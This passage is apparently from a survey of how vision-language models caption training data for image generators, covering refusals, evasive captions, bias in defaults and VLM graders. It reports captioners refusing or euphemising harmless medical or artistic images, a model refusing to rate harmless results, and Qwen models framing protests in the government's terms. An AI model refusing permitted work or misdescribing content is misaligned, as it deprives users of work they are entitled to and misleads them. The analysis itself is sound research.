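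Newer models still refuse some harmless requests. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) tested 11 VLMs and found that attaching a blank image made refusals much more common for harmless prompts on sensitive topics, but not for neutral instructions. This may be why captioners seldom refuse the neutral instruction "Describe this image", though tests with blank images can't show how they respond to a picture of a wound.

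### Four ways to handle a refusal

A pipeline can store the refusal as the caption, drop the image, accept a vague description or fall back on the alt-text. To see how the results differ, suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs of surgery, 400 of which show an open wound. The captioner writes "surgery" for every photograph without a wound but refuses to describe a random half of the 400 with one. None of its captions mentions wounds.

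The table gives the share of "surgery" images that would show a wound, calculated with the same formulas as the earlier bird and kitchen examples.

| What happens to the 200 declined photographs | No guidance (w = 1) | Guidance strength w = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Another captioner describes them all as "surgery" | 40% | 40% |
| The refusal becomes the caption | 25% | 8% |
| The pipeline drops them | 25% | 25% |
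| They get a vague caption without the word "surgery" | 25% | 8% |
| They get alt-text, half of which includes "surgery" | 33% | 22% |

Guidance exaggerates the difference between images captioned "surgery" and the collection as a whole. If photographs of wounds stay in the collection without that word, guidance makes generated pictures of surgery less likely to show wounds. Dropping those photographs from the collection removes this difference, so the share stays at 25%. The same would be true if the captioner always declined the same 200 photographs. Real samplers follow the formula only loosely, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

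The easiest mistake is to store the refusal as a caption, because simple software handles an apology like any other text. The generator then trains on photographs of surgery with captions such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." If the captioner refuses to describe wounds, nudes and rifles in similar words, the apology becomes a label for all of them, and the generator learns what these pictures look like without learning what to call them.

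In the VISTA audit, 8.3% of Qwen2-VL's responses were empty, 10.4% were explicit refusals and 21.6% were safety disclaimers. A check for missing text would find only the empty ones. *Cultural Counterfactuals* (2026), a study of bias in VLMs, used a language model to look for both explicit refusals and evasive answers with no real content. Developers could check captions the same way.

Dropping an image when the captioner refuses to describe it keeps a bad caption out of the training data, but the picture is lost too. Developers seldom report how often this happens. According to *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's filters removed unsafe captions and personal information from the generator's training data, but the report includes no counts. It also states that each image had both an original and a synthetic caption, so removing one caption may not have removed the image.

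For MONET, Aubin and colleagues left failed captions empty. They report that each field they added, including the captions, is 97% to 100% complete, so as many as three million images could lack a caption from a particular captioner. They do not report how many of those failures were refusals, and some may have been software errors. Most of the affected images probably still have a caption from one of the other three captioners.

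A VLM can also remove images before captioning starts. *BlendFusion* (2026) asks a VLM to reject any image that would be hard to caption accurately, such as an extreme close-up with no nameable subject. This rule is unrelated to safety, but a VLM that avoids naming certain subjects might also reject pictures of them, leaving no caption to show why.

Falling back on alt-text keeps the image and may preserve useful details, such as the name of an operation from a hospital's web page. But the generator then learns about surgery from the kind of text that recaptioning was meant to replace. If all the other captions are long descriptions, the generator may also learn to associate short, untidy text with sensitive pictures. A short prompt on an ordinary subject might then make such pictures more likely. Using alt-text for a random share of all images, as Stable Diffusion 3 did, would weaken that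 association.

When a captioner refuses an image, another model can also caption it. *BCAmirs at SemEval-2024 Task 4* (2024), a study of persuasion in memes, used GPT-4 to write captions, but it declined to caption some memes. When a second instruction also failed, the study used captions from its own version of LLaVA. This happened for fewer than 10 memes in every 1,000. That figure is one of the few published counts, but the captions were for a text classifier, not an image generator.

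### Vague and euphemistic captions

A captioner can avoid a subject without refusing. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of excessive refusals, distinguishes three responses to "Describe this image": a direct answer, a refusal and a "safe completion", which tries to be both useful and safe. A safe completion may be the best response to a person in a chat, but as a training caption it can leave out what makes the picture different from others.

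Suppose the captioner describes the 200 declined photographs of surgery as "people in blue around a table", and 600 harmless photographs have the same caption. A quarter of the images with that caption then show an open wound. A user who asks for people in blue around a table could get an image of a wound without mentioning surgery. For safety, this is worse than a plain caption, which would have associated the wounds with prompts about surgery. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) illustrates the general problem that a generator retains a concept it learned under another name, even if later safety training covers the usual name.

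Aubin and colleagues publish captions that may be an example. The web caption of one photograph says a baby nurses while its father and brother look on, but none of their four captioners mentions nursing. Florence-2 describes a man and a woman holding a newborn with a cloth draped over them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite describes the brother holding the baby. The captioners may have avoided the subject or failed to recognise it. Either way, a generator trained on these captions would learn nothing about nursing from the picture.

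*From Pixels to Prose* (2024) compares captions written by Google's Gemini with the original web text. An automatic classifier flagged 0.13% of Gemini's captions as toxic and 0.75% of the originals. The paper presents this as a safety benefit, and much of it may be, because an image generator doesn't need insults in its training captions. But the classifier also flags explicit content, so Gemini's rate would fall if it avoided plain words for nudity, and the percentages don't distinguish that from leaving out insults.

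One developer, frustrated with evasive captions, built JoyCaption, an open VLM for people who train image generators. In the model card, the developer calls ChatGPT expensive and "heavily censored", and describes the performance of CogVLM, the captioner for Stable Diffusion 3, as "abysmal" outside safe-for-work material. JoyCaption is meant to cover sexual and non-sexual images equally, and its training data excludes illegal content. The developer also mocks captions that reduce a sexual image to shapes and substances, but the card gives no measurements, so it is better evidence of demand for franker captions than of how often captions are evasive. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, lists about 119,000 downloads for a version from May 2025.

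Yang and colleagues provide the best measurements of evasive descriptions, though only for Chinese politics. They looked for responses that advanced the Chinese government's account of a subject, such as calling a column of tanks on Beijing's Chang'an Avenue a "military parade". This happened in 8.8% of responses to the plain request for a description, about ten times the refusal rate. Across all their tests, it happened in 16.0% of responses to Chinese prompts and 5.9% of responses to English ones.

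The rate of government framing also rose with each of four generations of Qwen models, from 4.8% to 33.0%, while refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%. Those figures include questions without pictures, which produced far more of it, so the rates for captions alone are probably lower. The models also differ in size and design, so the rise may not come from a change in safety training. Human raters disagreed fairly often about what counted as government framing. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.7, found fewer than half of the cases that most human raters flagged, so the true rates could be higher.

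In the audit, a search for typical refusal phrases found 73% of explicit refusals but only 4.6% of the responses with government framing. A developer who switched to a newer captioner could therefore find fewer refusals and wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away.

Two of the audited models have written captions for training image generators. InternVL3-8B is one of MONET's four captioners, and *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026) used Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The paper's captioning instruction forbids imagining or hallucinating anything, but doesn't require the captioner to mark subjects it avoided. Wrong captions should have a tiny effect on most prompts, because few training images show these events. The effect could be much larger for a prompt that names one of the events, since even a few wrong captions may be a large share of the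 training examples for it.

### The DALL-E 2 filters

The best-documented parallel is OpenAI's filtering of DALL·E 2's training data, described in its 2022 *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. The company used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images, and set them to catch nearly all such images even if they also caught many harmless ones. The classifiers removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's rules.

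To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered copy produced less explicit content, as intended, but it also changed in unintended ways. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy drew more men than women, while the filtered copy drew almost only men. In another of OpenAI's examples, reproduced in the article *How OpenAI Reduces risks for DALL·E 2*, the filtered copy almost never drew guns for "military protest".

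OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%. The company suggests that women appear more often in sexualised images and that the classifiers may also have been biased. If the two words had been equally common at first, these cuts would have lowered "woman" only from 50% to about 48% of their combined uses. That seems too small to explain the change for "a ceo". The filter may have removed more women from some kinds of picture than from others, or the generator may have amplified the difference.

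To correct the imbalance, OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. It then gave each remaining image x this weight in training:

weight(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, as if it appeared four times. The weights brought the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" to within 1%. Further training with them made the filtered copy behave much more like the unfiltered one on the known problem prompts.

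Dropping every image that a captioner declines would have a similar effect to these filters. But OpenAI could measure the damage by counting words in captions, because the removed images still had them. An image that a captioner declines has no usable caption, so a developer would need alt-text or another captioner to make the same count. Reweighting would also work less well. If the captioner declines every image of some kind and the developer drops them, no images of that kind remain to be given extra weight. If the developer keeps them with the refusals as captions, extra weight would only repeat the bad captions.

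### Planned and unplanned removal

Developers can have good reasons to keep a concept out of a generator. OpenAI wrote that without filters on its training data, DALL-E 2 would learn to produce explicit images on request and might sometimes produce them for innocent prompts. It preferred to filter out too much because adding data later is easier than removing what a model has already learned. Some omissions in captions may also suit a developer's policy. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT removed the names of public figures from users' prompts, so a captioner that declined to name them would have served the same purpose.

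Planned filters make mistakes too. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024), Riccio, Curto and colleagues tested three classifiers on artistic nudity and found that their errors depended on gender and artistic style. Aubin and colleagues removed the 1.19 million images that at least one of three detectors flagged. They report that the removed images near one detector's cutoff were mostly mild or even safe, typically nudity in sculptures and paintings. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) warns that blocking subjects such as childbirth and menstruation could reinforce taboos. That paper studied the moderation of prompts and finished images, but a generator that never learned these subjects would cause the same problem.

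People can inspect and change a planned filter. Aubin and colleagues published one detector's score for every image they kept. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual images, partly because the old filters had made the generator less likely to draw women. A captioner's refusals, however, have no published threshold, and the policy behind them was written for conversations. The policy can also change when a team updates its captioner. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for interactive stories, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused to rate two harmless results, so the researchers kept the ratings from Sonnet 4.6.

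Refusals are also a poor safety measure unless the pipeline drops the image. If the pipeline stores an apology or a euphemism as the caption, the generator still trains on the image, and the caption lacks the words that would have made the image easy for the developer to find.

No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of refusals on an image generator. A good experiment would mix legal, non-explicit images that safety-tuned captioners often decline, such as museum nudes, medical photographs and news pictures of protests, into a larger ordinary collection. A captioner that describes such images plainly would caption the whole collection. Researchers would then replace the captions of the declined images in each of the four ways, and train identical generators on each version and on the original plain captions. As a further control, they would drop the same number of images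 at random to separate the effect of refusals from that of having less data.

The test prompts should include the sensitive subjects, related harmless ones such as "a doctor" or "a marble statue", and vague phrases from the evasive captions. People should grade the images, since a VLM grader might refuse the same kinds of pictures that the captioner refused.

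## Captions about people and the defaults they create

A user who types "a photo of a mechanic" leaves the mechanic's gender, age and ethnicity to the generator. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) tested five generators on 3,217 gender-neutral prompts about everyday situations, with 200 images per prompt. The generators mostly drew women in scenes of care and men doing technical or physical work. They also drew too few women handling money.

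Training captions are part of the reason. A captioner can state a trait, guess it from weak evidence or just write "a person", and the captions that don't mention a trait determine the default, as in the example of the white kitchens. Suppose a collection has 20 old men and 80 younger ones, and the captioner mentions age for 16 of the old men and 8 of the younger ones. That leaves 76 men whose captions don't mention age, and only 4 of them are old. A generator that learned perfectly from these captions would draw an old man about 5% of the time when asked for "a man", although 20% of the men in the collection are old.

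### When people mention gender

Alt-text has this kind of skew because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Seshadri and colleagues found that 59.5% of LAION captions for their 62 occupations stated gender. For mechanics, captions stated it for 68% of the women but only 30% of the men. If 20 of 100 mechanics in a collection were women, the captions that don't mention gender would cover about 6 women and 56 men. The default mechanic would then be a woman 10% of the time, half of women's share of the collection. If captions for nurses had the opposite pattern and 80% of the nurses were women, the default nurse would be a woman 90% of the time.

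These omissions can make a generator seem to amplify bias. Seshadri and colleagues measured amplification for each occupation as:

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated images, and T is the percentage in the training images. For engineers, women make up 10% of the generated images and 25% of the training images, so amplification is |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 40 − 25 = 15 points. The comparison used 500 generated images for each occupation with each of four prompts, and 500 training images whose captions mentioned the occupation.

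Leaving out captions that stated gender accounted for about half of the fall in average amplification described earlier, from 12.6 points to 4.4, and choosing captions worded like the prompts accounted for the rest. Wording mattered partly because the same word can refer to different people. In LAION, "president" often means the head of a company or a local association, but Stable Diffusion mostly drew national leaders.

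Amplification fell to 0.7 points when the prompts were the training captions. But many of those captions stated gender, and the generator followed them 98% of the time. For captions that left gender out, amplification was 2.1 points, which is a better estimate of what the generator adds by itself.

Even the figure of 4.4 is an average over prompts with very different results. About 1 point of amplification remained for prompts beginning "A photo of the face of", but almost 9 remained for those beginning "A portrait photo of". Stable Diffusion drew mostly men for a portrait photo of an attorney and mostly women for a photo of an attorney at work. The default therefore depends on the rest of the prompt as well as the occupation.

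A much larger comparison also found that training data predicts most of these differences. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used automatic classifiers to label about 200 million people in an early LAION dataset. For thousands of words such as "sailor" and "homeowner", the researchers calculated the share of women in images whose alt-text included the word. A straight-line fit to these shares explained 63% to 64% of the variation in the share of women in images generated by two versions of Stable Diffusion. The count includes captions that state gender, so some of the unexplained variation may come from the mismatch that Seshadri and colleagues identified.

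### When captioners mention gender

Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, used six VLMs to write a one-sentence description of each of 2,130 COCO photographs. Each photograph showed one person, and half of the people were women. The table gives the results for five of the VLMs. Its last two columns apply each VLM's rates to the invented collections of mechanics (20% women) and nurses (80% women) to calculate the share of women among people whose captions don't state gender.

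| VLM | States gender of women | States gender of men | Default mechanics who are women | Default nurses who are women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 93.5% | 89.4% | 13% | 71% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 82.7% | 71.6% | 13% | 71% |
| Idefics3 | 81.6% | 65.0% | 12% | 68% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 60.4% | 49.0% | 16% | 76% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 19.2% | 22.9% | 21% | 81% |

Alt-text exaggerates the existing gender majority in each occupation. Recaptioning could have a different effect, because captions from four of the five captioners include gender more often for women than for men. If this difference is the same for every occupation, which the experiment did not test, recaptioning would shift every default towards men, including the default for nurses.

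In a collection with equal numbers of men and women, men would make up 62% of the people whose gender Qwen3-VL left out. By the power formula, a guidance strength of 3 would raise this share to 82% if the omissions were random within each gender. The share would stay at 62% if Qwen3-VL always left out gender for the same pictures.

All of this can happen even when the captions are correct. Every VLM tested got gender wrong in fewer than 2% of captions for either group. Gender was easy to identify in these photographs, though, because Xiang and colleagues kept only those for which human captions and separate human labels agreed on it.

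The VLMs made far more mistakes when they had to choose a pronoun. In another test, Xiang and colleagues showed them pictures of people at work and compared the probabilities of "his" and "her" as the next word in phrases such as "The doctor and his stethoscope". MiniCPM's error rate was 28 percentage points higher for women than for men, while Phi-3.5's was 13 points higher for men. A one-sentence caption can avoid pronouns by calling someone "a person", but a dense caption that mentions the same person several times is more likely to need them, so it may include more guesses about gender.

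A few examples in the instruction can also change how often a captioner states gender. Phi-3.5 stated it in 21% of captions without examples and in 91% with eight randomly chosen examples that all contained gender words. When all the examples showed women, it made more mistakes about men, and examples of men had the opposite effect. The captions' CLIP scores hardly changed with the gender of the people in the examples, so a developer who compares captioners by that score could miss a large difference in how they describe people.

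### The same images with different captions

Brack and colleagues tested how captions affect the gender of the people a generator draws. They used three generators from their million-image experiment that differed only in their training captions. One was trained on the original LAION captions, one on dense captions from InternVL2, and one on InternVL2 captions of random length. They generated 100 images for each of 150 occupations and classified the people in them with FairFace, a model that estimates gender from faces.

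Averaged over the occupations, 68% of the people in the training images were men. Before the extra training, 52% of the people Stable Diffusion 1.1 generated were men.

| Training captions | Men in the captions | Men in the generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Original LAION captions | 41% | 62% |
| Dense captions | 68% | 70% |
| Captions of random length | 67% | 70% |

Generators trained on either set of synthetic captions came close to the gender ratio of the training images. The generator trained on LAION captions shifted in the same direction, but by less. Its output did not reflect the gender balance of its captions, which mentioned women more often than men.

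Brack and colleagues conclude in the main paper that captions strongly influence a generator's bias. In the supplementary material, they suggest that the images may be the main influence, though the correlation is only moderate, and that the text encoder may also contribute. The results partly support both conclusions. The captions must have caused the 8-point difference between the generators because nothing else varied, but the bias of all three generators moved towards that of the images.

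The generator trained on LAION captions drew fewer men than the other two generators, although Bayes' rule suggests it should have drawn more. Men were 68% of the people in the images but 41% of those in the captions, so the captions must have stated gender about three times as often for women as for men, assuming their gender words were accurate. Images whose captions had no gender words would then be more than 68% male, which should have led the generator to draw more men.

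The most likely explanation is that the extra training was short. If much of the alt-text for pictures of bakers never mentions baking, a few thousand steps may do little to change what the generator draws for "baker", so the share of men stays closer to the starting model's 52%. Longer training would test this. If the explanation is right, the share should keep rising and eventually pass 70%.

The averages also hide large differences between occupations. For bakers, electrical engineers and taxi drivers, the generated images roughly followed the training images. For psychologists, men made up under 30% of the people in both the training images and the captions, but about 80% of those in the generated images. Brack and colleagues found few psychologists in the training data, so the generator may have relied on what it had learned earlier.

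FairFace sorts faces into two genders by appearance alone. It has no information about how people identify, and generated people have no gender identity. Classifiers can also rely on stereotypes. When Girrbach and colleagues compared their own classifier with human labels, it never confused men with women, but it sometimes assigned a gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden. A classifier that does this would label a generated electrician in a helmet a man because of a stereotype. Their classifier agreed with existing labels 90% to 97% of the time, depending on the dataset. If FairFace is about as accurate on generated faces, the 2-point gap between the training images and the synthetic-caption generators means very little.

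### Stereotypes in longer captions

Longer captions give a captioner more chances to add stereotypes. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma et al., 2024) compared COCO's human captions with three kinds of enriched caption for the same images. A VLM writes the ShareGPT4V captions, while FuseCap and CapsFusion use ChatGPT to merge existing captions with other information about the image. The researchers also trained a copy of the captioner BLIP on each set and checked the captions it wrote.

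| Captions | Average length (tokens) | Wrong gender | Gender gap in objects mentioned | Captions with an absent object | Wrong gender in BLIP's captions after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (COCO) | 11 | 0% | 7.0 | 0% | 3.1% |
| CapsFusion | 17 | 1.4% | 7.6 | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| FuseCap | 40 | 3.2% | 9.9 | 9.2% | 4.8% |
| ShareGPT4V | 166 | 2.5% | 24.9 | 20.7% | 3.4% |

In one example, the human caption describes a girl at a table with sandwiches and milk. The ShareGPT4V caption adds a man on a couch who is not in the picture and says his presence "suggests a family setting".

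The gender gap in the table is the average difference, in percentage points, between how often captions mention an object in pictures of men and in pictures of women. ShareGPT4V's captions mentioned handbags far more often for men, while human captions showed almost no difference. A generator trained on ShareGPT4V's captions could respond to a prompt for a person with a handbag by producing a larger share of men than the collection contains, because the word "handbag" would appear with too many pictures of men. It might also add handbags to women when nobody asked for them, because the captions would leave out many handbags that women carry.

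Hirota and colleagues conclude that more descriptive captions are more biased. They rely partly on LIC, which measures how much better a classifier can predict a person's gender from model-written captions than from human ones. LIC rose almost linearly with the share of objects the captions mentioned (R² = 0.99), but the comparison has only four sets of captions, and human captions score 0 by definition. Longer captions also give the classifier more true details, such as a beard or a dress, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more stereotyping. Captions that state the wrong gender or invent people are better evidence of harm.

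They also report that models trained on enriched captions amplified gender bias by an average of 30.9%. But when BLIP was trained on human-written captions, it also made more gender errors than those captions contained, and that increase was the largest of the four. Some of the amplification therefore comes from BLIP itself. The experiment trained only captioners, so it does not show how much of the bias would reach an image generator.

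### Ethnicity and culture

VLMs are much less accurate about race than about gender. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026), LLaVA identified gender correctly for 96% of faces from the FairFace dataset but race for only 56%. It was right for 99% of East Asian faces, 80% of White faces, 22% of Middle Eastern faces and 8% of Southeast Asian faces. If LLaVA captioned equal numbers of East Asian and Southeast Asian faces, and called every Southeast Asian face it got wrong "East Asian", nearly half the people captioned "East Asian" would be Southeast Asian. An image generator trained on those captions would have few examples labeled "Southeast Asian" to learn from.

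LLaVA also seems to use the setting as a clue. When the pictures showed more background, its accuracy rose from 24% to 52% for Latino faces but fell from 80% to 62% for White ones. Captions based on such clues could teach a generator to associate an ethnic group with certain places, even if many people there belong to other groups.

Racial and ethnic categories are vague, which is part of the problem. Girrbach and colleagues had two people label race or ethnicity in 648 images. On Cohen's κ, a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they agreed with each other at 0.65 and with the researchers' classifier at 0.64. A captioner can't be much more accurate than that if people disagree about the right answer. It can leave ethnicity out, but as with age, the default then depends on whether it does so equally for everyone. Some captioners also refuse questions about some ethnic groups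 more than others.

Captions can describe culture through activities and objects without naming anyone's ethnicity. Girrbach and colleagues had InternVL3-8B describe each of the 200 million people, then looked for topics that appeared in a group's captions more often than chance would predict. These included ageing, pregnancy, flowers and ice hockey for White people; Islam, weapons and the military for Middle Eastern men; and markets and several kinds of food for Southeast Asian people. The topics reflect the photographs as well as the captioner. They had also used country names and related words to find training examples for their ethnicity classifier, which makes regional topics more likely to appear. Still, a generator trained on such captions could learn to draw a White person for "pregnancy" and a soldier for "a Middle Eastern man".

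Whether captions name a culture's objects also matters. One of InternVL3's published captions describes "a person" in a white thobe and a headscarf held in place by a black cord called an agal. The caption doesn't specify gender, although thobes are usually menswear. A less capable captioner might write "a long white robe", and a generator trained on that caption would learn nothing about the word "thobe" from the picture.

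Generic descriptions can also narrow the meaning of ordinary words. If a captioner writes "wedding dress" for white gowns but "colourful traditional clothing" for the red saris of Indian brides, every image captioned "wedding dress" shows a white gown, even if half the brides in the collection wore red. Researchers could measure this problem by having captioners describe photographs of comparable objects from many cultures, such as wedding clothes, breads or musical instruments, and counting how often each captioner uses the specific name, a generic description or the wrong name.

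Asking a captioner to guess more might not help. In *Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models* (2025), BLIP-2 associated Middle Eastern faces most strongly with Jordan, whether the trait was "smart", "honest" or "creative". A captioner that guessed countries this way could teach a generator that people from a whole region look Jordanian.

Guesses about character are even riskier. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) tested VLMs with yes-or-no questions about personality. For at least 88% of the negative traits, the VLMs gave "yes" a higher average probability for Middle Eastern people than for people overall. These results are another reason to keep speculation about mood and personality out of captions.

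### Do good captioners reduce bias?

Brack and colleagues argue that well-made captions help a generator match its training images. This is plausible because a captioner describes the picture, while someone writing alt-text may be reporting a crime or advertising a product. Girrbach and colleagues found that when LAION alt-text contained crime-related words, the share of Middle Eastern people was about three times their share of the whole dataset, and the share of Black people was about one and a half times theirs. InternVL3's captions seldom used such words, so recaptioning could weaken a harmful association that comes from news coverage.

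The opposing argument is that a captioner replaces many writers' varied habits with its own. Xiang and colleagues' results suggest that even a very accurate captioner can shift defaults towards men by stating women's gender more often than men's. Hirota and colleagues' results suggest that a wordy captioner can also add stereotypes.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as less biased. Matching the training images more closely is an improvement only if those images are a good standard. In LAION-400M, about 42% of the people appeared to be men and 35% women, with the rest unclear or mixed. White people outnumbered Black people, the next largest group, by about four to one. In Brack and colleagues' experiment, better captions brought the generator closer to its training images but raised the share of men in its output from 52% to 70%, further from an even balance. Correcting that imbalance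 would require different images, extra weight for some of them or further training.

An experiment could show whether captioners add bias of their own. Researchers could caption one set of images with Qwen3-VL, then edit only the gender words to make three more versions of the captions: one that always states gender, one that states it equally often for men and women, and one that never states it. They would train the same generator from scratch on each of the four versions and compare the people it draws for each occupation with those in the training images.

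If the generator trained on the unedited captions drew more men than the one trained on equal rates, the captioner's habits would be the cause. If the two gave the same results, those habits would matter little for gender, at least for that captioner. The version that always states gender would test whether a generator that never saw a caption leave gender out responds to "a mechanic" by using everything it has learned about mechanics. That could be why Brack and colleagues' dense captions led to results so close to the images.

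## When similar models write the captions and grade the images

To find out whether a generator has learned a captioner's mistakes, someone has to compare its images with their prompts. A grader, often another VLM, now does most of this work. If the grader has the same weakness as the captioner, it may accept images that reflect the captioner's mistakes.

As an invented example, suppose a generator is given 100 prompts about position, such as "a dog to the left of a cat", and gets 70 right. An independent grader passes 90% of the correct images and 10% of the wrong ones, so the generator scores 63 + 3 = 66. A second grader, like the captioner, can barely tell left from right and mostly checks that both objects are there. It also passes 90% of the correct images, but it passes 80% of the wrong ones, so the generator scores 63 + 24 = 87.

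The developer then improves the captions, and the generator's true accuracy rises to 90. The independent grader's score rises from 66 to 82, but the score from the grader that shares the captioner's weakness rises only from 87 to 89. With 100 prompts, a 2-point change could easily be chance, so the developer might decide that better captions weren't worth the cost.

If t is the true accuracy, and a grader passes a share a of the correct images and a share b of the wrong ones, then:

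reported score = at + b(1 − t) = b + (a − b)t

A real gain of one point therefore raises the score by a − b points, which is 0.8 for the independent grader and 0.1 for the other.

The same model could also write the captions and grade the images, and misidentify the same kind of picture each time. In the earlier bird example, the captioner correctly labels 60% of the photographs of species A but always mislabels the same 900 photographs of species B as "A", so the generator draws species A only 40% of the time. Suppose the captioner also grades the generated images, and approves each kind of picture as often as it captioned that kind "A". It would pass 60% of the correct images and all of the wrong ones, for a score of 84%. At a guidance strength of 3, the true accuracy would fall to 19%, but the score would rise to 92%.

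### Where the roles overlap

In the best-known grading failure, GPT-4 did no better than chance at judging counting in the DALL-E 3 evaluation, which therefore needed human raters. Betker and colleagues had also told GPT-4 not to "nitpick" and to accept slightly deformed objects.

GPT-4 and human raters both ranked DALL-E 3 first, but they disagreed about the order of its rivals. On the original prompts, GPT-4 scored DALL-E 2 about two points above Stable Diffusion XL, while people rated DALL-E 2 45 Elo points lower. The two-point gap may be chance, and the human raters compared images in pairs, whereas GPT-4 passed or failed each one. The case also doesn't establish that the captioner and grader share a weakness, because the paper describes the captioner as unreliable about position and doesn't report how well it counted.

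In *Precision or Recall?*, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the problem of LLaVA checking its own captions, but they do not discuss a second overlap. BLIP-2 was one of the three captioners, and the benchmark used a model from the BLIP family to grade colour, shape and texture. If this overlap had favoured BLIP-2, generators trained on its captions should have done well on those tests. They came first in only one of six comparisons, but BLIP-2's captions also named far fewer objects than the other captioners' did, which could have hidden a small advantage.

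In i1, one Qwen model wrote the captions (Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B), another rewrote the prompts (Qwen3-4B), and a third graded the images for PRISM-Bench (Qwen2.5-VL-72B). Zeng and colleagues graded every generator on PRISM-Bench themselves because the official scores consistently differed from their own. VLMs also grade two of the other four benchmarks, DPG-Bench and LongText-Bench.

These three benchmarks guided most of i1's design, including the choice among five captioners. All five were Qwen models, so the comparison could not have revealed a weakness they all shared. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge relying mainly on automatic benchmarks. On those benchmarks, i1 scores close to Alibaba's Qwen-Image, but the researchers consider i1's images noticeably worse in overall visual quality.

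The models used to build and grade Qwen-Image overlap at least partly. Its text encoder is Qwen2.5-VL, according to Zeng and colleagues, and Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, graded its images with Qwen3-VL, a model from the same family. Tao and colleagues list Qwen-Image among the generators trained on model-written captions, but neither they nor Zeng and colleagues name its captioner or a reward model.

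Overlap can also be indirect. Kamath and colleagues name four recent benchmarks that use GPT-4o as the grader, and Tencent trained its low-hallucination captioner on captions that GPT-4o wrote. A generator trained on that captioner's output could therefore be graded by GPT-4o, which influenced its training captions without writing them.

### What graders miss

VLM graders are weak in some of the same areas as captioners. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the material that VLMs graded. The VLMs often missed the errors, in some cases more than half the time. They had particular trouble with position and fine details of composition, and often overlooked hallucinated content that contradicted the image.

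A grader from a different company may not solve this. *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found recurring mistakes in text that a VLM had written about images. The text confused left and right, gave wrong counts, named wrong colours in ambiguous light, and included plausible details with no basis in the picture. The paper attributed these mistakes to the limits of current VLMs in general.

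Small models can be especially poor graders. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) tested VLMs that choose which image to return for prompts about particular cultures. A 4-billion-parameter model barely beat random choice and did worse than a simple comparison of CLIP embeddings. It picked the first image listed 48.8% of the time, while a larger model from the same family showed almost no preference for position.

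GenEval doesn't use VLMs. It finds objects with a detector trained on COCO photographs, compares their coordinates to check their positions, and uses CLIP to identify their colours. This method has its own problem, which Kamath and colleagues call benchmark drift. When GenEval came out in 2023, its results matched people's judgments on 83% of images. As generators improved, their images looked less like the photographs the detector had learned from. In one example, the detector fails to find a correctly generated dining table.

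Kamath and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human judgements of GenEval images from eight generators. They also built a replacement, GenEval 2, with 800 harder prompts. The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the generators, without prompt rewriting.

| Generator | GenEval, automatic | GenEval, people | GenEval 2, Qwen3-VL | GenEval 2, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
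| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 9.1 | 4.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 21.1 | 15.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 23.1 | 16.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 33.8 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 44.6 | 31.0 |

GenEval's errors are mostly the opposite of the one in the invented example. It rejects images that people consider correct, which can still mislead a developer. Qwen-Image leads Gemini by six points on the automatic score, but people put Gemini slightly ahead. *EPIC* (2026) found the same kind of error in images made with its own method. GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 of those images that GenEval had failed and judged 190 (83.7%) correct. The review covered only failed images, so it could not find wrong images that GenEval had passed.

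A GenEval 2 prompt has between 3 and 10 elements, each an object, an attribute (including a number) or a relation. Qwen3-VL-8B answers a separate question about each one, and the image's score combines the probabilities Pᵢ that it gives to the N right answers:

score = (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ)^(1/N), with n = N

One clear failure lowers the whole score. When people judged one image correct and another wrong, this score ranked the correct one higher 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% when the same VLM answered a single question about the whole prompt. The single-question method also became less accurate for generators released after the VLM that graded them, and asking separate questions reduced this loss of accuracy.

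These results are evidence that VLM graders can detect errors of position or number. Qwen3-VL's scores largely followed the human pattern across skills, with low marks for counting and spatial relations. A grader as poor as the one in the invented example would have given those images much higher marks.

### Whether related models make the same mistakes

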